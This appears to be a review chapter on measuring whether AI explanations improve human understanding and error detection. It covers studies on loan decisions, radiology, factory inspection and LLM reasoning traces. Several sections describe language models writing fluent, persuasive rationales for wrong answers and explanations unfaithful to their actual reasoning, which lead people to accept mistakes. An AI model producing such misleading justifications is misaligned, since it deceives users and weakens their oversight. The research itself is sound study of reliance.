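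Earlier research that Xuan and colleagues review suggests which explanations raise scores. In a study of a university admissions algorithm, Cheng and colleagues found that interactive explanations and explanations that showed the algorithm's inner workings each improved tested understanding. Showing the inner workings did not improve people's ratings of their own understanding, possibly because it gave them too much information at once. Bove and colleagues found that showing people several counterfactuals improved both their tested understanding and their satisfaction. Huysmans and colleagues found that people understood models presented as tables better than those presented as trees or rules. A survey by Rong and colleagues also found that interactivity tends to help.

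The admissions result showed the opposite error, in which people learned more about the algorithm without feeling that they had. A company that chose explanations only by people's ratings of their own understanding might have rejected one that worked.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Readers can also make mistakes by inferring things that an explanation never stated. Xuan and colleagues tested this with 200 people in the UK, 79 percent of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. Each saw explanations of models that predicted whether someone was at high risk of a disease. The models were simple enough for the researchers to make every explanation completely faithful, which ruled out unfaithful explanations as the source of readers' mistakes.

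There were four kinds of explanation: a bar chart of how important each health measurement was to the model overall, the chart of two measurements described above, a counterfactual, and the model itself, as a formula or a decision tree. Participants judged two statements about each one and could answer true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". Only one of the two statements could be judged true or false from the explanation. For example, one statement about the bar chart was that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase their predicted risk of diabetes. The correct answer was "cannot infer", because the bars showed how much each measurement mattered but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the risk.

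On statements that the explanation settled, participants were right 85 percent of the time with the two-measurement chart, 68 percent with the bar chart, 53 percent with the counterfactual and 50 percent with the model itself. They did worse on open statements with every kind of explanation. Their best result was 39 percent, with the counterfactual, compared with the 33 percent expected from choosing at random among the three answers. People who did well on the settled statements were not significantly better at recognising the open ones.

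Participants rated the two charts easier to understand than the counterfactual or the model itself. They did read the charts more accurately, but they recognised missing information less often with the charts than with the counterfactual. A rating of how easy an explanation is to understand may therefore be a fair guide to how well people take in what it states but a poor guide to whether they know what it leaves out. The same caution applies to ratings of how readable a reasoning trace is.

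Confidence didn't help separate good readings from bad ones either. On settled statements, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who answered wrongly. The reverse was true on open statements about the bar chart and the model itself.

Some participants may have answered the open statements from general knowledge, without misreading the chart. Most people have heard that a high BMI goes with diabetes, and they may have called the statement true for that reason. Participants may also have avoided "cannot infer" because they expected a test question to have a definite answer. So the study probably overstates how often readers misread explanations in ordinary use. Still, anyone who answers from medical knowledge is assuming that the model learned the same thing, and the chart gives no evidence that it did.

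The same mistake could cost Ana money. If the lender tells her that she would have got the loan had her monthly debt payments been $300 lower, she may conclude that debt was the main reason she was refused. The counterfactual shows only that this change would have been enough. Another change might have been easier, and some other fact might have counted more heavily against her.

### Crediting a system with abilities it lacks

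People can also misjudge what a system can do. Sieker and colleagues measured this in an experiment with systems that answered questions about greyscale copies of pictures. For each answer, participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the system had identified colours, shapes and materials correctly, had understood the scene and was competent overall. These ratings also test participants' understanding of the systems, because the researchers knew that the systems had received no colour information.

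For greyscale inputs, the average colour rating across systems and picture sets was about 1.7 among people who saw only answers and 2.2 among people who also saw explanations. This may be partly because the explanations mentioned colours as if the systems had seen them. One system, when asked whether a picture contained more large yellow shiny objects than metal things, referred to "a large yellow shiny cylinder" in its explanation. The researchers suggest that the systems guessed colours from the question or from context, since a tree, for example, is usually green.

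This error is real but fairly small. Ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale, since all the greyscale answers were wrong and participants could see the pictures. Shape ratings also rose, from about 2.2 to 2.8, which may have been justified, since a greyscale picture still shows shapes. With computer-generated pictures of simple objects, people who saw explanations rated the system's colour ability further below its other abilities than people who didn't. With photographs, the explanations did not make this distinction clearer. The explanations may therefore have helped some participants locate the fault while raising everyone's ratings overall. Participants also saw a mixture of systems and of colour and greyscale inputs, so they had little chance to learn what any one system could do, as a regular user might.

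An automatic score would have missed the problem. Sieker and colleagues also used software to compare the systems' explanations with reference explanations from the datasets. The similarity scores for colour and greyscale inputs differed by at most 0.02, although people rated the systems very differently in the two conditions.

### A protocol for testing a claim of understanding

A company can combine these methods to test a claim that its explanations help people understand a system:

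1. State what people are supposed to understand. If the claim is about how the system works, the rating question should ask about that explicitly and give examples of what low, middling and high ratings mean.
2. Assign people at random to study the same cases for the same length of time, either with the system's answers alone or with answers and explanations. Add a third group that gets answers with empty explanations, such as "The application was refused because it did not meet the requirements for approval." Eiband and colleagues used explanations without useful information, called placebic explanations, to study trust. If the real explanations raise ratings no more than the empty ones do, their content probably isn't what makes people feel that they understand.
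3. Ask everyone to rate their understanding before they know what the test will involve.
4. Test everyone on new cases without explanations. Use forward and counterfactual simulation, and include cases that the system gets wrong and changes that make no difference to its answer. Then show each group what it studied again, and ask about some statements that the material leaves open, with "cannot tell" as a possible answer. Record people's confidence in each answer.
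5. Show people their results and ask for a second rating. Then have them write down how they think the system works. The written accounts can reveal which false beliefs lie behind the wrong predictions. They belong at the end because, as Chromik and colleagues note, explaining something to oneself can improve one's understanding of it.

The main result is the difference between the groups in ratings and in test scores. Suppose people who saw only answers rate their understanding at 4 out of 7 and predict 12 of 20 new cases correctly. If people who saw explanations rate themselves at 5 but also get 12 right, the explanations made them feel they understood more without improving their predictions. If they get 16 right, they learned something about the system. Their scores might also improve without their ratings rising, as happened with the admissions algorithm. A company that collected only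 ratings would then wrongly conclude that its explanations had failed.

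## Measuring whether explanations help people catch AI errors

Good scores on a test of understanding don't show that people will reject an AI system's wrong answers. To find that out, researchers have to give people both right and wrong answers and record which ones they accept.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, which is the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't measure this ability, because they may trust the system since it tends to agree with them, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. Counting how often people follow the advice doesn't either, because someone who follows every recommendation of a highly accurate system will usually decide correctly without having judged any of them.

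### What the experiment has to include

Researchers need to know which of the AI's answers are wrong and include enough wrong answers to estimate how people respond to them. If each participant sees eight wrong answers, accepting one more raises that participant's rate of accepting them by 12.5 percentage points, so measuring a difference of five or ten points reliably takes many participants. Including more wrong answers makes the estimate more precise, but people who see many mistakes may become warier than they would be in ordinary use, so researchers should report what share of the answers was wrong.

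As in a test of understanding, the comparison group should see the same answers without explanations. A comparison with people who get no AI help mixes the effect of the explanations with the effect of the answers. If the product normally shows a confidence score, both groups should see it, because a low score is already a warning.

Studies should report acceptance rates for right and wrong AI answers separately. It also helps to know what people would have answered on their own, since someone who accepts a right answer might have reached it without the AI. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a multi-step procedure, which lets people answer before they see the AI's advice. But asking for an answer first can change how people treat the advice.

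### Accuracy, acceptance and discrimination

Suppose staff at Ana's lender review its model's recommendations to approve or refuse loans. The lender's written policy determines which decision is right. Because there are only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision. Staff who see only the recommendations accept 80 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Staff who also see explanations accept 90 percent of the right ones and 50 percent of the wrong ones.

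If the model is right 80 percent of the time, staff without explanations decide correctly in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 76 percent of cases, and staff with explanations do so in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82 percent. The lender could truthfully report a six-point gain in accuracy, even though its staff now accept half of the model's mistakes. In every 100 cases, they reject 8 right recommendations instead of 16, but accept 10 wrong ones instead of 8. The explanations therefore leave the lender worse off if accepting a wrong recommendation costs more than four times as much as rejecting a right one. The gain also depends on how often the model is right. If it were right only half the time, perhaps because a new kind of applicant had started to apply, both groups would decide correctly in 70 percent of cases.

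The lender may also want to know whether the explanations improved its staff's judgement or just made them readier to agree. Psychologists separate the two with a sensitivity index called d′ (pronounced "d prime"). The idea is that each recommendation gives the reader an impression of how right it looks, and the reader accepts it if the impression passes some threshold. Right recommendations look better on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong ones pass too. The index is the distance between the average impression of right recommendations and the average impression of wrong ones, measured in standard deviations. A reader who lowers the threshold accepts more of both kinds, and d′ stays the same. The formula is

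d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of right answers that people accept and F is the share of wrong answers that they accept. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve: z(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of the curve lies. For 50 percent it is 0, for 80 percent 0.84, for 90 percent 1.28 and for 40 percent −0.25.

Staff had a d′ of 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 without explanations and 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 with them. They therefore discriminated slightly better with explanations, even though both acceptance rates rose by ten points, because they wrongly rejected half as many right recommendations. If explanations had only made them more willing to agree, accepting 90 percent of the right recommendations would have meant accepting about 57 percent of the wrong ones, as the last column of the table shows.

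| | Recommendations alone | With explanations | If staff only became readier to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40% | 50% | 57% |
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.28 | 1.09 |
| Correct decisions if the model is right 80% of the time | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Correct decisions if the model is right 50% of the time | 70% | 70% | 66% |

Accuracy can rise by almost five points without any improvement in people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The lender might have got the same result by telling staff that the model is usually right. But d′ can also mislead when reported alone, since here it rises along with the share of wrong answers people accept, so researchers should report it with the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. d′ also assumes that impressions of right and wrong answers follow normal curves with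 the same spread, and it has no finite value for anyone who accepts all or none of the answers of one kind, which often happens when there are few wrong answers.

### Highlighted words and polished arguments

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online for an experiment with three tasks. Participants judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. Other groups also saw explanations of either the AI's answer alone or its top two answers. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition.

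The researchers picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that each could correct the other. The AI got 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions right. In earlier experiments, the AI had often been much more accurate than the people it advised. When the AI is that much better, it is hard for people to do better than accepting all its answers, so those experiments were a poor test of whether people can spot its mistakes.

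For the reviews, the explanations highlighted influential words or phrases. The researchers found no program that could explain the logic questions well, so one of them took explanations of the right options from a preparation book, shortened them, and wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same style. When the AI chose a wrong option, people read a polished argument for it. That argument could be plausible, but the AI had no part in writing it, so it couldn't be a faithful account of the AI's reasoning.

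The AI's advice made people more accurate in all three tasks, and the explanations added no significant improvement. On beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time alone, 89 percent with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88 percent when the AI also explained its answer. But on beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI got 42 of the 50 beer reviews right, so a one-point gain in accuracy on those would cancel a loss of about five points on the eight it got wrong.

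Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by 5 percent compared with showing only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes themselves and learned to rely on the AI less. Participants found out after each review whether they had been right, which would have helped them learn this.

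The researchers also tried adding an argument for the runner-up whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone who doubts an answer still has to find a better one, which is harder on a logic question with four options than on a review that is either positive or negative. On the reviews, participants preferred highlights chosen by a person to the AI's, but these did not significantly change their accuracy.

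### Seeing exactly how the model works

The explanations in these experiments were imperfect, so faithful ones might do better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using models simple enough to show in full. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied facts about an apartment by fixed weights and added up the results. The model used either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and people saw either the weights or only the predicted price. All four versions gave the same prices after rounding, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from the presentation.

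People who saw the weights of the two-fact model understood it best, as measured by how well they could predict its prices. But they didn't follow its prices significantly more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's prices. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than its users. The last two apartments in the test were unusual in having more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them too high. People who could see the weights corrected these prices less than people who couldn't.

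The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layouts. In the fourth experiment, they added a note about what made these apartments unusual, and seeing the weights was then almost no disadvantage. In the third, people estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than similar people had in the first two experiments. Estimating first may have made them look more carefully at the apartment. If so, experiments that ask people for their own answer first may underestimate the harm an explanation does in a product that doesn't ask.

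The explanation that taught people the most about the model did not help them catch its mistakes. There were only a few unusual apartments, but the disadvantage appeared in three of the four experiments, and unfaithful explanations can't have caused it. Overtrust doesn't explain it well either, because people who saw the weights did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments. They seem to have overlooked a visible warning sign.

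A misleading explanation can hide a fault in the whole system. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked experts in law and criminal justice whether they trusted a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender. The experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust it when they saw an explanation that left out race and gender and cited facts such as prior jail time than when they saw the classifier's actual rules. Knowledge of the subject evidently doesn't protect people from an explanation that omits what they would object to. But the experts judged the classifier as a whole, so the study didn't measure how many wrong bail decisions they would have accepted. It also compared the misleading explanation only with the actual rules, so the figure doesn't show how much the explanation would increase trust compared with no explanation.

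### Factory workers and radiologists

Explanations did help in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which tested people on work from their own professions. Workers from one shift at a Siemens electronics factory each inspected 200 product pictures for faults such as missing components. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists each examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw the AI's prediction as a score from 0 to 100, and people assigned to the explanation group also saw a heat map of the image areas that led to the score.

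In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of people's accuracy on faulty and faultless products, or on X-rays with and without lesions. The d′ values are approximate because they are calculated from each group's average acceptance rates.

| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
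| Right predictions accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| d′ | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

With the heat maps, the factory workers accepted more correct predictions and far fewer wrong ones, and they worked just as quickly. A greater willingness to agree with the AI can't explain this, because it would have led them to accept more wrong predictions too.

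The radiologists also became more accurate but accepted more of the AI's mistakes, much like the staff in the loan example. Their discrimination improved only slightly, if at all. Both groups of radiologists identified 90.4 percent of the X-rays with lesions, so the whole gain must have come from the X-rays without lesions, where accuracy rose from about 68 to about 77 percent. Heat maps made them less likely to see a lesion that wasn't there. A hospital might well want fewer false alarms, but this result doesn't show that the radiologists became better at catching the AI's mistakes.

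The tasks may explain the difference. In both, the explanation made the AI's claim more specific, but the factory workers could check that claim more easily. They had a picture of a faultless product beside the one they were inspecting, so if the heat map highlighted a component that matched the picture, they could see at once that the warning was false. A radiologist who looks at a highlighted shadow still has to decide whether it is a lesion.

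In both experiments, people who saw heat maps were slightly more accurate on average than the AI alone, while people who saw only the score were less accurate than the AI. The AI alone reached 95.6 percent accuracy in the factory task and 82.2 percent on the X-rays.

### Why the comparison changes the verdict

Reviews that pool many experiments can seem to contradict one another about whether explanations help, often because they compare people who see explanations against different baselines. Bansal and colleagues give an example from a study by Lai and colleagues, in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, people with an AI's advice and explanations 74.6 percent, and the AI alone 87.0 percent. The explained advice looks like a great success when the baseline is people working alone, but the people who received it were still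 more than 12 points less accurate than the AI alone. Measuring what the explanations themselves contributed would require another group that saw the advice without them.

Four reviews have pooled such comparisons. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined nine articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) similarly combined 27. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments on people working with AI, with and without explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) reviews 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results.

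Each figure in the table is a standardised difference, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 moderate. A positive figure means people working with AI did better.

| Review | Compared with people alone | Compared with AI advice without explanations | Compared with the better of people alone and AI alone |
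|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.07, not significant | Not pooled |
| Haag | 0.52 | 0.09 | Not pooled |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 | Not pooled | −0.23 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 | Not pooled | −0.35 |

The comparison with people alone shows that AI advice helps, and the figures are similar in reviews that looked only at explained advice and reviews that didn't. A vendor could quote the 0.52 from Haag's review as evidence that its explanations work, but most of that gain probably comes from the AI's answers. The comparison with the better of people alone and AI alone helps in deciding whether to involve both, and it suggests that an organisation interested only in the measured result would, on average, do better to use whichever performs better alone. Many organisations don't have that choice, because the law or concern for safety requires a person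 to make the decision.

Only the comparison with unexplained advice isolates the effect of explanations, and that effect is close to zero. If scores follow a normal curve, a difference of 0.09 means that a person who saw explanations would outscore a person who saw only the AI's advice about 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if explanations were useless. Some experiments in Haag's comparison group showed a confidence score with the AI's answer, so the effect may vary with the information people already had.

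Haag also found that the weaker experiments reported larger benefits. He rated each study's risk of bias, considering factors such as whether participants were randomly assigned to see explanations and whether the researchers might have reported only favourable results. The average benefit over unexplained advice was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, which is not significantly different from zero. It was 0.11 in studies with some risk and 0.28 in those with high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure fell from 0.09 to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Leaving out any single study made little difference.

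Some explanations may help even though the average effect is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74, which includes both substantial harm and substantial benefit. The type of explanation doesn't account for much of this variation. In Haag's review, none of the three types (highlighted inputs, examples and counterfactuals) did significantly better than the others.

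The two reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues differ on explanations. In 2024 they found no significant link between whether the AI gave an explanation and how well people performed with it. In 2026 they found that people's gains over working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. This may be because generative AI produces more useful explanations than the older systems that dominated the 2024 review. But the 2026 finding covers only gains over working alone, and it comes from comparing different experiments, in which the AI, the task and the participants may also have differed. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each factor separately, didn't correct for the number of tests, and warn that the results don't establish causes.

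Readiness to agree could also produce the same pattern. The 2026 review found larger gains where the AI was better than people at the task. In those conditions, an explanation that made people accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, would raise their scores, as it did in the loan example when the model was right 80 percent of the time. The review would need separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers to show whether the explanations did more than that. The AI agents may also have missed or misread studies. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and say that larger independent checks are needed.

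### How far "more trust, no better error detection" holds

Explanations increase people's trust in AI on average, but only modestly. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in trust. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the result mainly reflects how much trust people reported. It also doesn't distinguish between systems that deserved more trust and systems that didn't. In the apartment experiments, seeing how the model worked didn't make people follow it more.

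There is less direct evidence about error detection than the number of pooled studies suggests, because Haag and Schemmer and colleagues pooled overall accuracy. A small average effect could mean that explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, as with the beer reviews, or that people ignored the explanations. Distinguishing these possibilities requires experiments that report results separately for the AI's wrong answers. In the experiments by Bansal, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Senoner and their colleagues, explanations helped people correct the AI's mistakes in two of the six tasks, the book reviews and the factory inspection. In the other four, people did worse at correcting mistakes when they had explanations, although the difference for the radiologists was fairly small.

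Raees and Papangelis found similarly mixed results when they looked at attempts to improve appropriate reliance through explanations and other changes to how people received advice. Seven studies reported an improvement, five reported harm and six found no clear effect. Twenty of their 22 studies tested novices, so they provide little evidence about experts. The experts in Senoner's factory caught more errors with explanations, but the radiologists, who were also experts, did not, so expertise alone doesn't ensure that explanations help.

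Given the evidence on classifiers and other systems built for one task, no one should assume that explanations reduce the number of mistakes that get through unless someone has measured how often users accept wrong answers with and without them. The factory experiment shows that a developer can establish this benefit for a particular task, but it doesn't establish the benefit for other tasks, even ones that use the same kind of heat map.

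## Applying the same measures to language-model explanations

Unlike a heat map or a list of weights, a language model's explanation gives readers a written argument for believing an answer, and the model can write one for a wrong answer too. For an experiment on difficult factual questions, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct. It gave a paragraph of supporting detail each time. A system's ability to argue for its answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. The argument helps readers only if they can tell that arguments for wrong answers are worse.

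### Accepting right and wrong answers

The published data from three experiments are enough to calculate how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Those rates can then be used to calculate d′, which measures how well people told the two apart.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates eight problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Four of the eight answers were wrong. The researchers wanted readers who could follow an argument about mathematics, physics or chemistry but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

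The researchers assigned 25 people at random to each of five groups. One group saw only R1's answers, another also saw its full reasoning traces, and another saw short summaries of the traces. A fourth group saw one-sided rationales. The researchers gave a different model, DeepSeek-V3, each problem and R1's answer and told it to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. The fifth group saw V3's arguments for and against each answer.

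Kim and colleagues tested 308 US adults on questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta answered eight questions for each person and got half of them wrong. It gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links to real web pages, or with both an explanation and links. Participants could open the links but had agreed not to search the web.

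In the third experiment, reported in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications. Participants decided alone, then decided again after seeing advice from an AI that was right on 70 percent of the applications. One group saw only the advice. The others could also consult five standard explanation methods, including counterfactuals and scores for each fact about the applicant. Depending on the group, they used a dashboard with tabs, a chat operated by buttons, a version of that chat that took up their own initial reasons, or a free conversation with an assistant built on GPT-4. The GPT-4 assistant chose among the same five methods and put the results into prose, so the experiment comes close to testing what fluent conversation adds to a given set of explanations.

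The table combines published figures with values calculated from them. Half of the exam answers were right, so the percentage of wrong answers accepted equals the percentage of right answers accepted plus 100, minus twice the accuracy of people's judgments. For the reasoning traces, that is 76.0 + 100 − 2 × 60.4 = 55.2 percent. For the loans, both acceptance rates are calculated from how often people agreed with the advice and how often they decided correctly. Those two figures are rounded, so the loan results are approximate. All the d′ values are calculated from the group rates.

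| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exam problems** | | | |
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.58 |
| One-sided rationale | 75% | 58% | 0.46 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |
| **Factual questions** | | | |
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
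| Links | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |
| **Loan applications** | | | |
| Advice only | 76% | 70% | 0.2 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 0.1 |
| Chat with buttons | 90% | 87% | 0.2 |
| Chat that took up people's own reasons | 85% | 85% | 0.0 |
| Conversation with GPT-4 | 87% | 93% | −0.4 |

The levels aren't comparable between experiments, so differences within an experiment are more informative. On the factual questions, d′ is below zero without links because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. The wrong answers therefore looked more plausible than the right ones, and people accepted them more often.

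On those questions, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 5. The difference between these two effects was not significant, so the slight rise in d′ is weak evidence that people judged better. Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, a significant difference. When Theta gave both links and an explanation, the explanation brought acceptance of wrong answers back up from 68 to 77 percent, almost the level without links.

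In He and colleagues' study, explanations did worst on the loan task. Every group with access to explanations followed the AI's advice significantly more often than the group without them, but none was significantly more accurate. People who talked to GPT-4 accepted about 93 percent of the wrong advice. When participants had started with the right decision and the AI then gave the wrong one, those who saw only the advice kept their own decision 57 percent of the time on average, compared with 29 percent of the time for those with the dashboard and 11 percent for those with GPT-4.

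People who started out wrong switched to the AI's right answer 35 percent of the time after seeing only the advice and 60 percent of the time after using the chat with buttons. With GPT-4 they switched 48 percent of the time, which was not significantly more than with advice alone. So the more fluent conversation led people to abandon more of their own correct judgements without correcting more of their mistakes. However, the researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the other four, so this result needs to be independently replicated.

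### Whether the exam traces were uninformative

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided rationales are "persuasive but not informative", and that only presenting arguments both for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures for traces do not fit this conclusion well. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 2. If traces had only made people more willing to agree, people who accepted 76 percent of the right answers would have accepted about 70 percent of the wrong ones, but they accepted 55 percent. Traces also produced the highest d′ of the five conditions and the same accuracy as arguments for and against.

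Palod and colleagues state in their introduction that traces and rationales significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but the rates they report don't support this. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That share was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3 percent, compared with 41.9 percent for traces, 43.6 for summaries, 43.9 for one-sided rationales and 40.9 for arguments on both sides. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people in the group without explanations knew too little to judge an answer on its own.

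The paper also describes the arguments for and against as the only condition in which people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group without explanations. Its second set of rates, which differs slightly from the first, contradicts this, because summaries also raised acceptance of right answers, from 60.4 to 66.0 percent, and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, from 54.2 to 51.0 percent. In the same set, the trace left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged, at 54.0 percent.

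These results do not establish whether the traces helped a good deal or not at all. With 25 people in each group, every acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements. The published 95 percent interval for the share of wrong answers accepted with a trace runs from 44 to 63 percent. The difference in d′ between the trace and the bare answer is about 0.4, with a rough interval of about −0.1 to 0.9 if all the judgements are treated as independent.

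The published significance tests don't settle the matter either. They compare each of the other conditions with the one that showed arguments for and against, so they never compare the trace with no explanation. Two of the twelve tests on people's judgements were significant. People who saw only the answer were less accurate than people who saw both sides (p = 0.032), and people who saw a one-sided rationale accepted more wrong answers than people who saw both sides (p = 0.017). The paper mentions no correction for running twelve tests. It also gives simpler estimates of the same two differences, and both are compatible with no effect. For example, people who saw both sides were 7.3 points more accurate than people who saw only the answer, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

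So the study can't rank the explanations. It gives some reason to suspect that people accept more mistakes when they read a rationale written to defend an answer than when they read arguments on both sides. That is plausible even without the study, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

An example in the paper gives some idea of the arguments against an answer. R1 had correctly found that an integral equals π²/4 − 2. The argument against this answer listed mistakes that a solver could have made, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, or computing a smaller integral as −1 instead of 1, which would have changed the answer to π²/4 + 2. It didn't show that R1 had made any of these mistakes, and R1 hadn't. An argument like this can make readers more cautious without helping them judge whether the answer is right. If that were its only effect, readers would also have accepted fewer right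 answers than people who saw no explanation, but they accepted slightly more. However, they saw the supporting argument too, and no group saw only the argument against, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

As in the lender's case, the comparison also depends on how often the model is right. When half of the answers were wrong, people judged them equally accurately with traces and with two-sided arguments. If the model were right 90 percent of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would judge 73 percent of the answers correctly with traces, 66 percent with two-sided arguments, and 59 percent with no explanation. People who read traces would still accept more of the wrong answers than people who read two-sided arguments, 55 percent compared with 47.

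### Explanations that feel helpful

After each exam problem, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided rationales, 72 percent of the arguments for and against, 64 percent of the summaries and 57 percent of the reasoning traces. These differences are large enough to be convincing even with so few participants.

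People's ranking of the explanations is close to the reverse of how closely each was connected to R1's reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the one-sided rationales after being given the problem and the answer, but nothing about how R1 had reached that answer. Such a rationale can match R1's method only by coincidence or because there is one obvious way to solve the problem. R1's trace was at least part of the process that produced the answer, even if its faithfulness is in doubt, yet people found it the least helpful. A developer who chose explanations by asking users whether they now understood the system would have chosen the one-sided rationales, which had the least connection to it.

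People also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well when they rated the trace helpful. According to counts worked back from the published percentages, people who called a trace helpful accepted about 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones (84 percent). When they called it unhelpful, they accepted about 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones (22 percent). Feeling helped may have made people careless, or they may have called the trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right. Either way, a user's report that the reasoning made sense is poor evidence that the user has checked it.

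Ratings of quality were also a poor guide to whether answers to the factual questions were right. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justification for Theta's explained answers at an average of 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Without explanations or links, the averages were 2.58 and 2.81. An explanation also raised people's confidence after seeing a wrong answer from 4.92 to 5.47, and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65 to 28 percent. That drop matters because a follow-up question is one way a chatbot user might discover a mistake. Participants never got a reply to their questions, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have discovered.

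Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while they watched them use ChatGPT. Nine took its responses, at least to some extent, as accounts of how it had reached its answers. Some pointed to the links in a response, and others to the step-by-step layout of a mathematical solution. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this view. One thought ChatGPT had learned to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find that useful. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates how easily people can mistake text that supports an answer for a report of how the system found it. The exam study's question about whether "the AI reasoning" had helped may have encouraged this confusion.

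People may also be unable to tell when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study by Manasi Sharma and colleagues in which people rated responses with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as responses with genuine ones when they saw each response on its own. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that ratings measure plausibility.

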